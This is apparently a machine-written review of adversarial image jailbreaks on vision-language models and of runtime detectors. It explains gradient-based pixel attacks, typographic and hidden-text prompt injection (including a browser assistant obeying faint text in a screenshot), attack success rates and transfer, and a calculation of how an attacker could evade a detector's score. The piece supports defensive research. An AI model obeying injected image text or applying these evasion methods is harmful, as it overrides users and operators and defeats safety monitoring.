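# Detecting adversarial image jailbreaks at runtime when the model itself can be broken with full access

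## How an image can jailbreak a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned documents and operate a computer from screenshots. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. An image jailbreak is an image that makes a VLM comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One possible defence is a runtime detector, a check that decides, while the model is serving a request, whether the accompanying image is an attack.

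### From pixels to an answer

Most open VLMs consist of a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The visual encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. The connector, which in Qwen3-VL is a two-layer neural network, merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one vector of the length the language model expects. The language model then takes these vectors and the user's text as input and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

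The language model receives an image in the same form as text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the vector for any other token. Anyone who chooses the pixels therefore controls part of the language model's input, and controls it more finely than someone who can only type words.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, a small open VLM from Google. The model is given an image of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" Its language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and outputs the token with the highest score, in this case "stop". NVIDIA then adjusted the pixels in 20 small steps, each computed to raise the score of "go" relative to "stop". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1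 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after all 20 it led by 13.7 to 5.6, which makes "go" more than 3,000 times as probable as "stop". The same method also made the model answer "eject", which a designer of traffic software probably would not have planned for.

These words are harmless, but the same kind of search can produce a jailbreak if the attacker sets a harmful answer as the target.

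### What safety training does

Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that a refusal becomes the most probable reply to a harmful request. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) note in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* that developers commonly use instruction tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also add safeguards in the prompt. The model may still be able to produce the harmful answer, but training has made that answer improbable. A jailbreak is an input that makes it probable again.

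Turning a language model into a VLM can undo some of this work. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which further training on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's refusals. It also lists eleven families of open VLMs, none of whose developers applied safety training to the finished VLM.

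Some vision-language models answer harmful requests without any attack, so a claimed jailbreak needs a comparison with an ordinary image or no image at all. In one published example, an image seemed to make the open model LLaVA write a fake news article about a politician. Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request with no image and got a nearly identical article. In their own experiments, they measured how much the image raised the rate of answers that were both harmful and of practical use to the person asking.

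### Three kinds of attack image

An optimised perturbation is a change to pixel values that an attacker computes from the model's gradients to make the model behave in a chosen way. NVIDIA's altered traffic light is an example. The change can be too small for a person to notice, and it contains no text. Optimised perturbations are the main subject here, but experiments on them often include two other kinds of attack image.

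A typographic image shows a harmful request or instruction as readable text and needs no optimisation. *FigStep* (2023) paraphrases the forbidden request, draws it as text above a list with three empty items, and adds a harmless written prompt that asks the model to fill in the list. This requires no access to the model's weights. Its success depends on the model and on how the text is rendered. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested 1,000 harmful prompts and reports that text drawn as an image succeeded 8% of the time on GPT-4o and 22% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the same prompts as plain text succeeded 36% and 47% of the time. Letters six pixels high almost never worked. According to *StructBreak* (2026), typographic attacks have become much less effective against newer models such as GPT-5 as developers have added defences aimed at them.

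Near-invisible text is writing that a person overlooks but a model can still read. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave describe hiding instructions in faint light blue text on a yellow background. The AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser read the instructions from a screenshot and treated them as commands. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the better the text blends into the picture, the harder it is for the model to read as well. In the experiments of *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), fading the text almost to the colour of the page cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 0% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but left Gemini 3.1 Pro about as vulnerable as before.

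Attacks that write text into an image can overlap with those that use optimised perturbations. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that writes text into a photograph while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, the same limit researchers often place on optimised perturbations.

A method that works against one kind of attack can fail against another. Software that extracts text from images can catch a typographic attack but not an optimised perturbation. Compressing the image may spoil a delicate pixel pattern but leaves large letters legible. Simple statistics can fail too. Chen and colleagues examined an attack that hides its request among the tiles of a photo collage, and found that neither pixel randomness nor compressed file size reliably separated the attack tiles from ordinary photographs.

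### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients. The attacker uses the gradient to find whether slightly increasing each colour value in the image would move the model closer to the target answer or further from it. The attacker then shifts every value a little in whichever direction helps, computes a new gradient from the changed image, and repeats the process.

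Often the attacker also accepts a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the budget ε requires

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

A budget of 16/255 lets each red, green or blue value change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. After each step, the standard algorithm, projected gradient descent, moves any value outside this limit back within it. A real attacker may not use a budget at all. NVIDIA points out that hiding the changes may not matter when a fully automatic system processes the image and no person sees it, and that an attacker with fewer constraints is more likely to succeed.

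To build a jailbreak, Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of harmful prompts and harmful answers and searched for a single image that minimised

L(image) = − Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(answerₙ | promptₙ, image).

Here pₘ is the probability that model m assigns to the nth answer, given the nth prompt and the image. The loss L falls as the harmful answers become more probable. Because L sums over many prompts, the search favours an image that works for all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues call an image universal if it draws out harmful answers to many different requests. An attacker can reuse such an image with new questions.

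An attacker with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs, as a customer of a commercial service does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this query access. The attacker can estimate gradients from many queries, or can compute an image on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works against a model it was not computed on.

### Two attackers

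The attacker may be the user, who controls both the image and the written request and wants an answer that the model's developer has tried to prevent. The image doesn't need to look normal, because there is nobody else in the conversation to deceive.

A third party can also plant the image where someone else's model will read it. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) lists the usual goals, including leaking information and triggering actions the user never authorised. In the Comet attack, for example, an attacker put faint text on a web page. When a user took a screenshot and asked the browser's assistant about it, the assistant passed the hidden text to the language model without separating it from the user's question. The assistant could act with the user's privileges, including on sites where the user had logged in, such as a bank or an email provider.

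Security researchers call this second attack indirect prompt injection. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) distinguishes it from jailbreaking. A jailbreak gets past the model's safety training, whereas an injection overrides the instructions of the user or the application. An instruction to open an email is harmless in itself, so a model might follow it without any jailbreak.

The third party also controls less of the image. Someone who buys a banner advertisement can change only that part of the screenshot. An attacker can restrict the search to those pixels, but NVIDIA found that the resulting patches worked only with pixel-perfect placement. Moving, rotating and relighting the image at random during the search makes a patch more robust to those changes.

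A runtime detector helps only when someone other than the attacker runs the model, since an attacker who runs it can leave the detector out. A service that hosts an open model still faces white-box attacks, because attackers can download the same weights, use them to prepare an image, and upload it to the service.

### Where a detector can sit

A detector can examine a request at four points along the path from image to answer:

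image (check the pixels) → visual encoder (check its output) → connector → language model (check its activations) → answer (check the text)

A check on the pixels needs nothing from the VLM. For example, *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses features of the image itself to look for adversarial examples.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how similar the visual encoder's output vector is to each of a fixed set of text descriptions. A small classifier then checks whether the pattern of similarities looks normal. They tested this on attacks that make a model mislabel a picture, which is easier than jailbreaking a chat model.

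Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. SALLIE, the detector of Azov and colleagues, runs the language model once over the image and text and reads the activations at the last position, which can reflect everything before it. At each of several layers, it finds the most similar examples in a stored set of harmless and malicious inputs and computes the share that are malicious. It flags the input if the average share across layers reaches a threshold. The check finishes before the model starts its answer. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) stresses that this saves the operator from generating an answer to a malicious request. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can install such a check.

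A check on the model's answer can run only after the model has written one, and sometimes several. *JailGuard* (2023) describes a system that makes altered copies of the input, sends each copy to the model and compares the replies. If the replies differ too much, the system flags the original input as an attack.

### How to measure a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and flag everything above a threshold. Suppose researchers test one on 100 attack images and 100 harmless images. At one threshold, it flags 90 of the attacks and 5 of the harmless images. Its true-positive rate, the share of attacks it flags, is 90%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is 5%. At a lower threshold, it might flag 97 attacks but also 20 harmless images. The threshold an operator uses is the detector's operating point, and it determines both rates.

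Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. The 200 images in the example form 10,000 pairs of one attack and one harmless image. If the attack scores higher in 9,600 of them, the AUROC is 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

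A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator needs. Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's threshold to flag at most one in 1,000 harmless inputs during calibration, because false alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. A test with 100 harmless images is too small to confirm that limit, since a single false alarm would give a rate of 1%.

A detector can also have a low AUROC on an unfamiliar kind of attack. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on LLaVA in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. The table gives their results for MML, which disguises a written request, for example by mirroring or encoding the text, and for VAJM and UMK, which use optimised perturbations.

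| Detector | What it reads | MML | VAJM | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | input and output | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| GradSafe | gradients | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| HiddenDetect | activations | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Liang and colleagues' own | activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

HiddenDetect is nearly perfect on VAJM and slightly worse than guessing on MML. GradSafe ranks every MML attack above the harmless inputs and almost every UMK attack below them, so reversing its scores would fix the UMK result but ruin the MML one. The last row suggests that a single detector can detect all of these attacks. But the attacks are designed only to change the model's output, and an attacker who knows about the detector can also try to manipulate its score.

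Schaeffer and colleagues studied image jailbreaks on more than 40 open VLMs and could easily jailbreak any model whose weights they used to compute the image. They concluded in 2025 that a robust defence should include detecting whether an input image is currently jailbreaking the model. If an attacker with white-box access can jailbreak every model, can a defender detect the attack as it happens?

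## Attack experiments with full access to the model

In 2023, three groups of researchers computed images that made open vision-language models produce text their safety training should have prevented. Schaeffer and colleagues then ran the same kind of attack on many more models and tested whether an image computed on one model works on another. More recent experiments cover a different model design and several models from 2025.

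### The first attacks

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that refuses ordinary users also holds up against someone who searches for the worst possible input. In their first experiments, on text, the better of two search methods could alter up to 30 tokens of the prompt, and it made the open chat model Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, the researchers built test problems on GPT-2, an older model, and used brute force to make sure that each had a solution. The search method solved only 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure on Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was safe.

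Images were much easier to attack. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so gradients can guide the search directly. Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, all small open VLMs, and succeeded every time. Their test was lenient, since an answer counted as toxic if it contained the target word anywhere. One attacked model began to explain how to get away with murder. The researchers thought its advice was rather poor, but they attributed this to the model's limited ability and expected a better model to give more usable advice.

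In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) found that one image can work for many requests. They computed the image from only 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. They showed it to MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions, some on subjects the sentences did not cover, and judged the answers by hand. When each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, the image raised compliance with requests about violence and crime from 50% to 80%. With no limit on the changes, compliance with requests for disinformation rose from 49% to 91%. Qi and colleagues compare the method to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising its input rather than its weights. The 66 sentences act as examples of a harmful way of answering, and the model generalises from them.

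However, MiniGPT-4's safeguards were weak even without an attack. It complied with about half of the requests about violence when the image was an ordinary photograph of a panda. LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat is a better test because Llama 2 Chat had more thorough safety training. On a benchmark of prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, this version of LLaVA produced toxic text 9% of the time with an ordinary image and 52% of the time with an attack image.

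In *Image Hijacks*, also first released in 2023, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) measured how small the change to the image can be. They attacked the same combination of LLaVA and Llama 2 Chat and hand-graded its answers to 100 new harmful requests.

| Largest change per colour value, of 255 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 4% | 10% | 8% | 76% | 92% | 92% | 90% | 64% |

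Almost all of the increase comes between 2 and 8 brightness steps. Removing the limit made the attack less effective. Bailey and colleagues suspect overfitting: the model reproduced the kind of opening the search had rewarded but did not go on to answer the question.

They also tested attacks that a third party might use against a user. An image with a budget of 8/255 made the model give users a link of the attacker's choice 99% of the time. Another made it write a command that would email the user's request to the attacker, and this worked 73% of the time. A patch in a fixed position covering 7% of the picture was enough for the link attack, but a patch that could appear anywhere had to cover about half of it. Making the model answer from a false fact was harder. An image with no limit on pixel changes made it answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome in 85% of test questions, such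 as by naming the Tiber as the river beside it, but at 8/255 this fell to 5%.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would eventually work too, and Bailey and colleagues' comparison supports this. GCG, a text attack published in 2023, jailbroke the same model on 82% of requests, less than the best images but more than the image with no budget. GCG succeeded only 13.5% of the time on the link attack and 0% on the email attack.

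### An attack on more than 40 models

By 2024 there were many such papers, but they were hard to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that most attacked a few VLMs, often built on the same older language models, and that each defined success differently. Many measured only toxic language, which is not always harmful and is rarely useful to a criminal. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to elicit answers that would help someone do harm, and to vary the model systematically.

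Their search minimised the loss L given above, the negative log-likelihood of such answers. In most experiments, they attacked either one model or eight at once. The loss is summed over the models, so an image has a high loss if it leaves the answers very improbable on even one of the eight. Nothing in the loss keeps the image close to its starting point, so the results concern images that may look like anything. Schaeffer and colleagues tried starting from random noise and from a photograph, and it made no difference. The evidence on small perturbations comes from Qi and colleagues and from Bailey and colleagues.

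The prompts and answers came from three datasets. Two of them had 416 pairs for the search and 104 for testing. For the third, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote requests on 51 harmful topics, such as fraud and espionage, and Meta's Llama 3 wrote the answers because Claude consistently refused to. This dataset had 48,000 pairs for the search and 12,000 for testing.

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and evaluated more than 40 VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a family of VLMs built from different combinations of visual encoders, language models and training data. The researchers added 18 of their own by pairing each of six newer language models with three choices of visual encoder. They attacked 30 of the VLMs one at a time, and also computed images against three groups of eight.

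Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (both harmful and useful for the harmful purpose), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100%. A score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not success on 87.5% of the requests. The researchers had also tried two smaller models built to classify harmful text, but reported Claude's scores because the smaller models often disagreed with the researchers' own judgement.

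Every image jailbroke the model it was computed on and worked on requests that were not used to compute it. Computing an image took fewer than 500 gradient steps, and the number was similar whether or not the underlying language model had been safety-trained.

This comparison shows only that safety training of the language model beforehand did not slow the attack. The finished VLMs had no safety training of their own, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well the attack would work on a complete VLM trained to refuse, let alone one whose training included attack images.

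More surprisingly, finding an image that jailbroke all eight models in a group took about as many steps as finding one for a single model, and the search reached about the same loss.

Based on these results, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed runtime detection as one of several research directions, alongside making VLMs themselves more robust. They did not build or test a detector.

### Transfer between models

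Schaeffer and colleagues mainly set out to study transfer. Other researchers had found that text jailbreaks computed on open models could work on commercial chatbots, and images that fooled one image classifier often fooled others. If image jailbreaks also transferred, an attacker would not need the target's weights. The table summarises what Schaeffer and colleagues found.

| Image computed on | Tested on | Outcome |
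|---|---|---|
| One VLM | Other VLMs, including some with the same visual encoder or language model | Little or no transfer |
| Eight VLMs | VLMs outside the group | Little or no transfer |
| One VLM | Three VLMs with the same starting weights and extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, against about 87.5% on the attacked model |
| One VLM after one pass through its training data | The same VLM after three passes | Score of about 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
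| One VLM | A VLM with the same starting weights but a different order of training | No transfer |
| Eight very similar VLMs | A ninth | Close to the highest possible score, unless the ninth was the one with a different order of training |

A seemingly minor difference in the order of training stopped the attack completely, even when the researchers computed the image on eight closely related VLMs. The developers of the attacked VLM trained the connector and the language model together from the start, while the other VLM's developers trained the connector alone first and then trained both. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how the connector feeds the encoder's output into the language model. They also suggest that an image has so many possible pixel values that the search can easily settle on a combination that works only on the attacked models.

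Other groups had reported more transfer. Qi and colleagues found that an image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, and from 9% to 18% on LLaVA. But they reported the most successful of several images for each pair of models, and toxic language is easier to elicit than a useful answer to a harmful request. Bailey and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the model to produce an exact sentence. An image computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together achieved this 99.8% and 81% of the time on those two models, but never on a third, BLIP-2. The image did make the sentence somewhat more probable on BLIP-2, so they suggested that an image computed on a larger group of models might transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues later tried this and found that it helped only when the models closely resembled the target.

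Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a paper by Niu and colleagues that claimed successful transfer to several open VLMs. Niu and colleagues counted any answer as a success unless it began with one of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense could count. Many of the success rates they compared differed by no more than about 5 percentage points, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates vary by about 10 points from random sampling alone, with no attack. These objections are strong, but they concern one paper. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that they largely failed to find transferable images despite serious efforts. More recent attacks transfer better, including to some closed models.

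The results also matter for a company that takes an open model, trains it further on private data and offers it as a service. An attacker has the original weights but not the company's version. The experiments with extra training data suggest that an image computed on the original would sometimes work on the company's version, though less well. Continued training would weaken it further. But if there are several public versions of the same model, an attacker could compute one image on all of them, which is the situation where Schaeffer and colleagues found strong transfer.

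### Models that turn images into tokens

The VLMs discussed so far all pass the visual encoder's output to the language model as continuous vectors, whereas early-fusion models use discrete tokens. Chameleon, an open early-fusion family from Meta, converts an image into 1,024 vectors and replaces each with an entry from a fixed vocabulary of image tokens, which the model processes in the same way as text tokens. This replacement works like rounding, in that a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the tokens unchanged, so the attacker can no longer use the gradient to work out how to change the image.

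Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this by training a small network as a smooth approximation of the rounding step. They computed gradients through this network and used them to change the image. Without an attack, the smaller Chameleon model gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of harmful prompts. One image computed on ten prompts raised this to 72.5% on 80 other prompts. GCG, the text attack, reached 50% in the same setting.

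Much of this success depended on leaving the imitation in place while the model answered. Rando and colleagues built two versions of it and used each to compute a separate image for every prompt. The images succeeded on 70% and 71% of prompts with the imitation running, but on only 0% and 47.5% when the researchers restored the real tokenizer. The image with the 72.5% result came from the version that fell to 0%, so it probably would not work on Chameleon as a company would run it. The 47.5% rate is a better guide to the risk for a hosted service. It is still far above the starting rate, but Chameleon's design seems to make the attack harder.

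The attack images did not transfer to other models. They never succeeded on the larger Chameleon model, and on a version of LLaVA they raised the rate of unsafe answers only from 8.8% to 10%. Rando and colleagues also measured the images' perplexity, which is how improbable a sequence of tokens is under the Chameleon model. Text attacks usually raise perplexity, so some filters flag high values. The attack images had lower perplexity than ordinary images, so such a filter would let them through.

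### Results on newer models

A recent paper does not always mean a recent model. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, attacked BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, both from 2023. Their method has no fixed perturbation budget. It minimises

average squared change per colour value + c × loss on harmful sentences,

where c sets how much the attacker cares about the harmful text compared with the appearance of the image. On BLIP-2, the share of toxic outputs rose from 33.7% with the original image to 69.2%. This is only slightly better than the standard method with a budget of 16/255, which reached 62.8%.

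Mia and Amini's own measurements do not support their claim that their changes are imperceptible, or the description of the changes as microscopic in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), an article from their university. On a standard index of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, their attack image scored 0.47. The image with a budget of 16/255 scored higher, at 0.60, and still had visible noise. *JaiLIP* is further evidence that these older models are easy to attack, but it does not show that the attack can be invisible.

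*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about current models. The researchers attacked three open VLMs from 2025 and limited how much each pixel could change. On MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful requests in 13 categories, their attack succeeded 84% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, 86% on InternVL3.5-8B and 98% on Gemma-3-12B.

These models may be harder to attack than those of 2023, but they are not immune. Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat the strongest competing attack by up to 68 percentage points, and in that case the competing attack succeeded at most 32% of the time. An operator who tested a new model only with an older attack could easily conclude that the model was fairly safe.

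Zhang and colleagues also computed two different jailbreak images for Qwen3-VL and gradually blended one into the other. Only 12 of the 21 blends they tried worked, and many of those in the middle failed. They then searched for a curved path between the same two images, and all 21 images they sampled along it worked. At least in this case, an attacker who has found two attack images can generate many more, so a detector that only recognises copies of known attack images would not be much use.

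### Untested attackers and models

The success rates in these experiments show what a capable attacker can do. They don't measure how often people use image jailbreaks in practice, because the researchers ran the models themselves and chose the requests.

A person who runs the model has little reason to use an adversarial image, because they can change the model directly. Rando and colleagues compared their image attack with a method that finds the direction in Chameleon's activations associated with refusal and subtracts it while the model runs. This method produced unsafe answers to 81% of prompts, more than their best image did. An image is useful mainly against a hosted copy of the model. The experiments only approximate that situation, because they did not include other safeguards a service might have, such as a filter on the model's answers.

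Many of the VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues tested share a visual encoder, a language model or training data, so the results for different models are not independent. Even if the 30 they attacked one at a time had been a random sample of all VLMs, success on all 30 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with nearly 10% of VLMs resisting the attack.

The researchers also computed their images only on VLMs whose language models had at most about 13 billion parameters, and the largest open models are many times bigger. *PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of multimodal attacks, includes bigger targets, among them Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B. However, it uses "white-box" for models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and it tests how well attacks carry over from one model to another. Its results therefore do not show how a 27-billion-parameter model would fare against an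 image computed specifically for it. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on the largest closed models, but Qi and colleagues write that OpenAI confirmed similar threats in private tests of GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model to accept images, and added protections before release. This suggests that size alone did not prevent the attack in 2023.

Training the model differently might help against these attacks. Rando and colleagues retrained Chameleon with circuit breakers, a method that changes a model's internal representations to prevent it from producing coherent harmful answers. They trained only on text attacks, then computed new images against the retrained model. Images made for individual prompts succeeded on 0% or 3.8% of prompts, depending on the version of the imitation network, down from about 70% before the retraining. The best image designed to work across many prompts succeeded on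 10%.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a model can resist an attacker who has its weights. But it comes from one small model and one attack method, and the researchers thought their attack could be much improved. Vicuna also looked robust in 2023 when text attacks failed on it, until Carlini and colleagues tested those attacks on problems with known solutions. Rando and colleagues did not run a comparable check on their images, so the low success rates could reflect a strong defence, a weak attack or both.

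## Theory: why the search succeeds and what limits detection

Bailey and colleagues made a safety-trained model answer most harmful requests by changing each colour value in an image by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. This works largely because an image has hundreds of thousands of colour values, and an attacker who knows the gradient can choose all the small changes so that their effects add up. It is harder to settle whether a defender can detect the altered image. Several theorems address this question, but most concern problems that differ from image jailbreaks in important ways.

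### How small changes add up

Let L be the negative log-probability of one harmful answer, so that the attacker wants to make L smaller. Let gᵢ be the gradient for the ith colour value, meaning the rate at which L rises as that value rises. If the attacker changes each value by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by approximately

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ.

The budget keeps every δᵢ between −ε and ε, so no single value can contribute more than ε|gᵢ|. The attacker gets the full contribution from all of them by lowering each value whose gradient is positive by ε and raising each value whose gradient is negative by ε. The loss then falls by about

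ε × Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

This is a first-order bound, which means that it treats the loss as a straight slope around the original image.

A 512 × 512 image has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 colour values. Suppose that they run from 0 to 1 and that the average size of a gradient is 0.0001. With ε = 8/255, each value can change the loss by only about three millionths. Together they can lower it by

(8/255) × 786,432 × 0.0001 ≈ 2.5,

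which makes the harmful answer about 12 times as probable.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because most of the contributions cancel when each value moves up or down by ε at random. The typical change in the loss is ε × √(Σᵢ gᵢ²), which is about 0.003 if the gradients are similar in size. A change of 0.003 makes the answer about 0.3% more or less probable. The aligned change is nearly 900 times as effective, although a person might see the same faint noise in both images.

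An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to find which way to change each of the image's 786,432 colour values. A single backward pass through the model produces all of these gradients and takes a few times as much computation as processing the image. A black-box attacker who tested the values one at a time would need a query for each.

The figure of 0.0001 is illustrative, since gradients differ between models and images and change during the search. The straight-line estimate also becomes less reliable as the changes grow. If β is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, the estimate can be wrong by up to (β/2) × Σᵢ δᵢ². When every value moves by 8/255, that sum of squares is about 774, so with a β of 0.0064 the error could be as large as the predicted fall of 2.5. The loss also can't drop below zero, and a colour value can't go beyond black or full brightness. In Chameleon,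 the rounding step makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere.

Attackers therefore recompute the gradient after each small step, and often need many steps. For an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million to become nearly certain, the loss must fall by about 14, far more than the 2.5 in the example. The success rates that Bailey and colleagues reported aren't linear in the perturbation size either, since they levelled off from 8/255 upwards.

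Still, the bound helps explain why safety training offers so little protection here. The training raises the loss for harmful answers on ordinary images, but unless it also makes the gradients smaller, an attacker can reduce the loss by as much as before.

### Counting the possible images

Each of the 786,432 colour values can take 256 levels, so there are 256^786,432, or about 10^1,900,000, possible images of this size. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible strings. Schaeffer and colleagues use this comparison, with slightly rounder numbers, to explain why their search jailbroke eight models as quickly as one and why the resulting images almost never worked on a ninth model.

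They conjecture that both results occur because the attacker has so many images to choose from. The search easily finds one that works on all eight models, but that image most probably works on no others. If so, attacking more models at once would not be enough to produce transfer, and an attacker would need to restrict the search in some other way.

The first-order estimate shows how both results could occur together. Suppose the eight models have completely unrelated gradients of similar size. An attacker who follows the sum of the gradients gets about 1/√8, or 35%, of the effect on each model that attacking it alone would have. In the example above, the loss would fall by about 0.9 on each of the eight. On an unrelated ninth model, the same change would act like random noise and move the loss by about 0.003 in either direction. However, the real models are not completely unrelated, and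 the estimate predicts that attacking eight models should be noticeably slower than attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues did not find this slowdown.

The conjecture has not been tested, and the number of possible images cannot be the whole explanation. Every pair of models in the transfer experiments had the same enormous number of possible images, but transfer ranged from none to nearly complete depending on how similar the models were.

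The number of possible images doesn't explain the ease of the attack either. A budget of 1/255 had little effect in Bailey and colleagues' experiments, even though it leaves three choices for most colour values, and so about 10^375,000 versions of a 512 × 512 image. Their images may have had a different number of pixels, but the count would still be enormous. A large set of images helps the attacker only if some of them lower the loss far enough and the attacker can reach them by following the gradient.

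### Why an attack image can look harmless

The perturbation budget limits how visible the change is to a person. People notice edges, objects and patches of the wrong colour, and a shift of a few brightness steps per pixel produces few of these. JPEG compression and camera noise often change ordinary photographs by similar amounts, so the size of the change does not identify an attack.

A visual encoder's first layer computes weighted sums over all the colour values in a patch, and later layers combine the results across the whole image. A pattern that matches the weights can change these sums a lot while barely changing each pixel. The budget limits each δᵢ, but the encoder's output depends on how all of them line up with the weights.

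*Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), points out that a small distance is also a poor test of whether an image has kept its meaning. Stickers on a stop sign, a change of lighting or a slight rotation can exceed any plausible distance limit without changing what the sign means. Dropping the limit makes the problem meaningless, because an attacker could repaint the stop sign as a yield sign. Nobody has a precise definition that covers the cases in between.

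Detectors look for subtler traces than a person would, such as unusual statistics in the pixels or activations. Carlini and Wagner examined ten such methods for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial images were not. Many of the methods failed even against an attacker who did not know which one was in use.

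A first-order approximation suggests why an attack can often avoid leaving such traces. An attacker can try to lower the jailbreak loss while keeping a detector's score constant. In this approximation, doing so adds one restriction to a search over 786,432 values, because the change must be perpendicular to the gradient of the detector's score. If θ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the jailbreak loss, and the attacker limits the overall length of the change (the square root of Σᵢ δᵢ²), the restriction multiplies the achievable fall in the loss by sin θ. The attack keeps all of its effect at 90°, 87% at 60° and 17% at 10°.

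A detector is therefore hard to evade in this way only if almost anything that makes the jailbreak work also raises the detector's score. A detector that relies on an incidental feature of past attacks, such as a particular noise texture, may detect those attacks perfectly and still be easy for a new attacker to evade. The calculation applies only to one small step against a detector with a usable gradient, so it can't predict how a particular detector will perform.

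### Detection is about as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for image classifiers, detecting an attack is closely related to resisting it, even though a detector doesn't have to work out the right answer.

In Tramèr's setting, every image has one correct label, and a detector is a classifier that can also reject its input. The detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. A robust classifier cannot reject, so it must label all of these images correctly. By Tramèr's theorem, anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at distance ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's.

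Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier runs the detector and returns the label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

Suppose an attacker made x̂ by changing x by at most ε/2. The search must find an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another image x′ first, then x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance and accepted x′, so its label for x′ must be correct.

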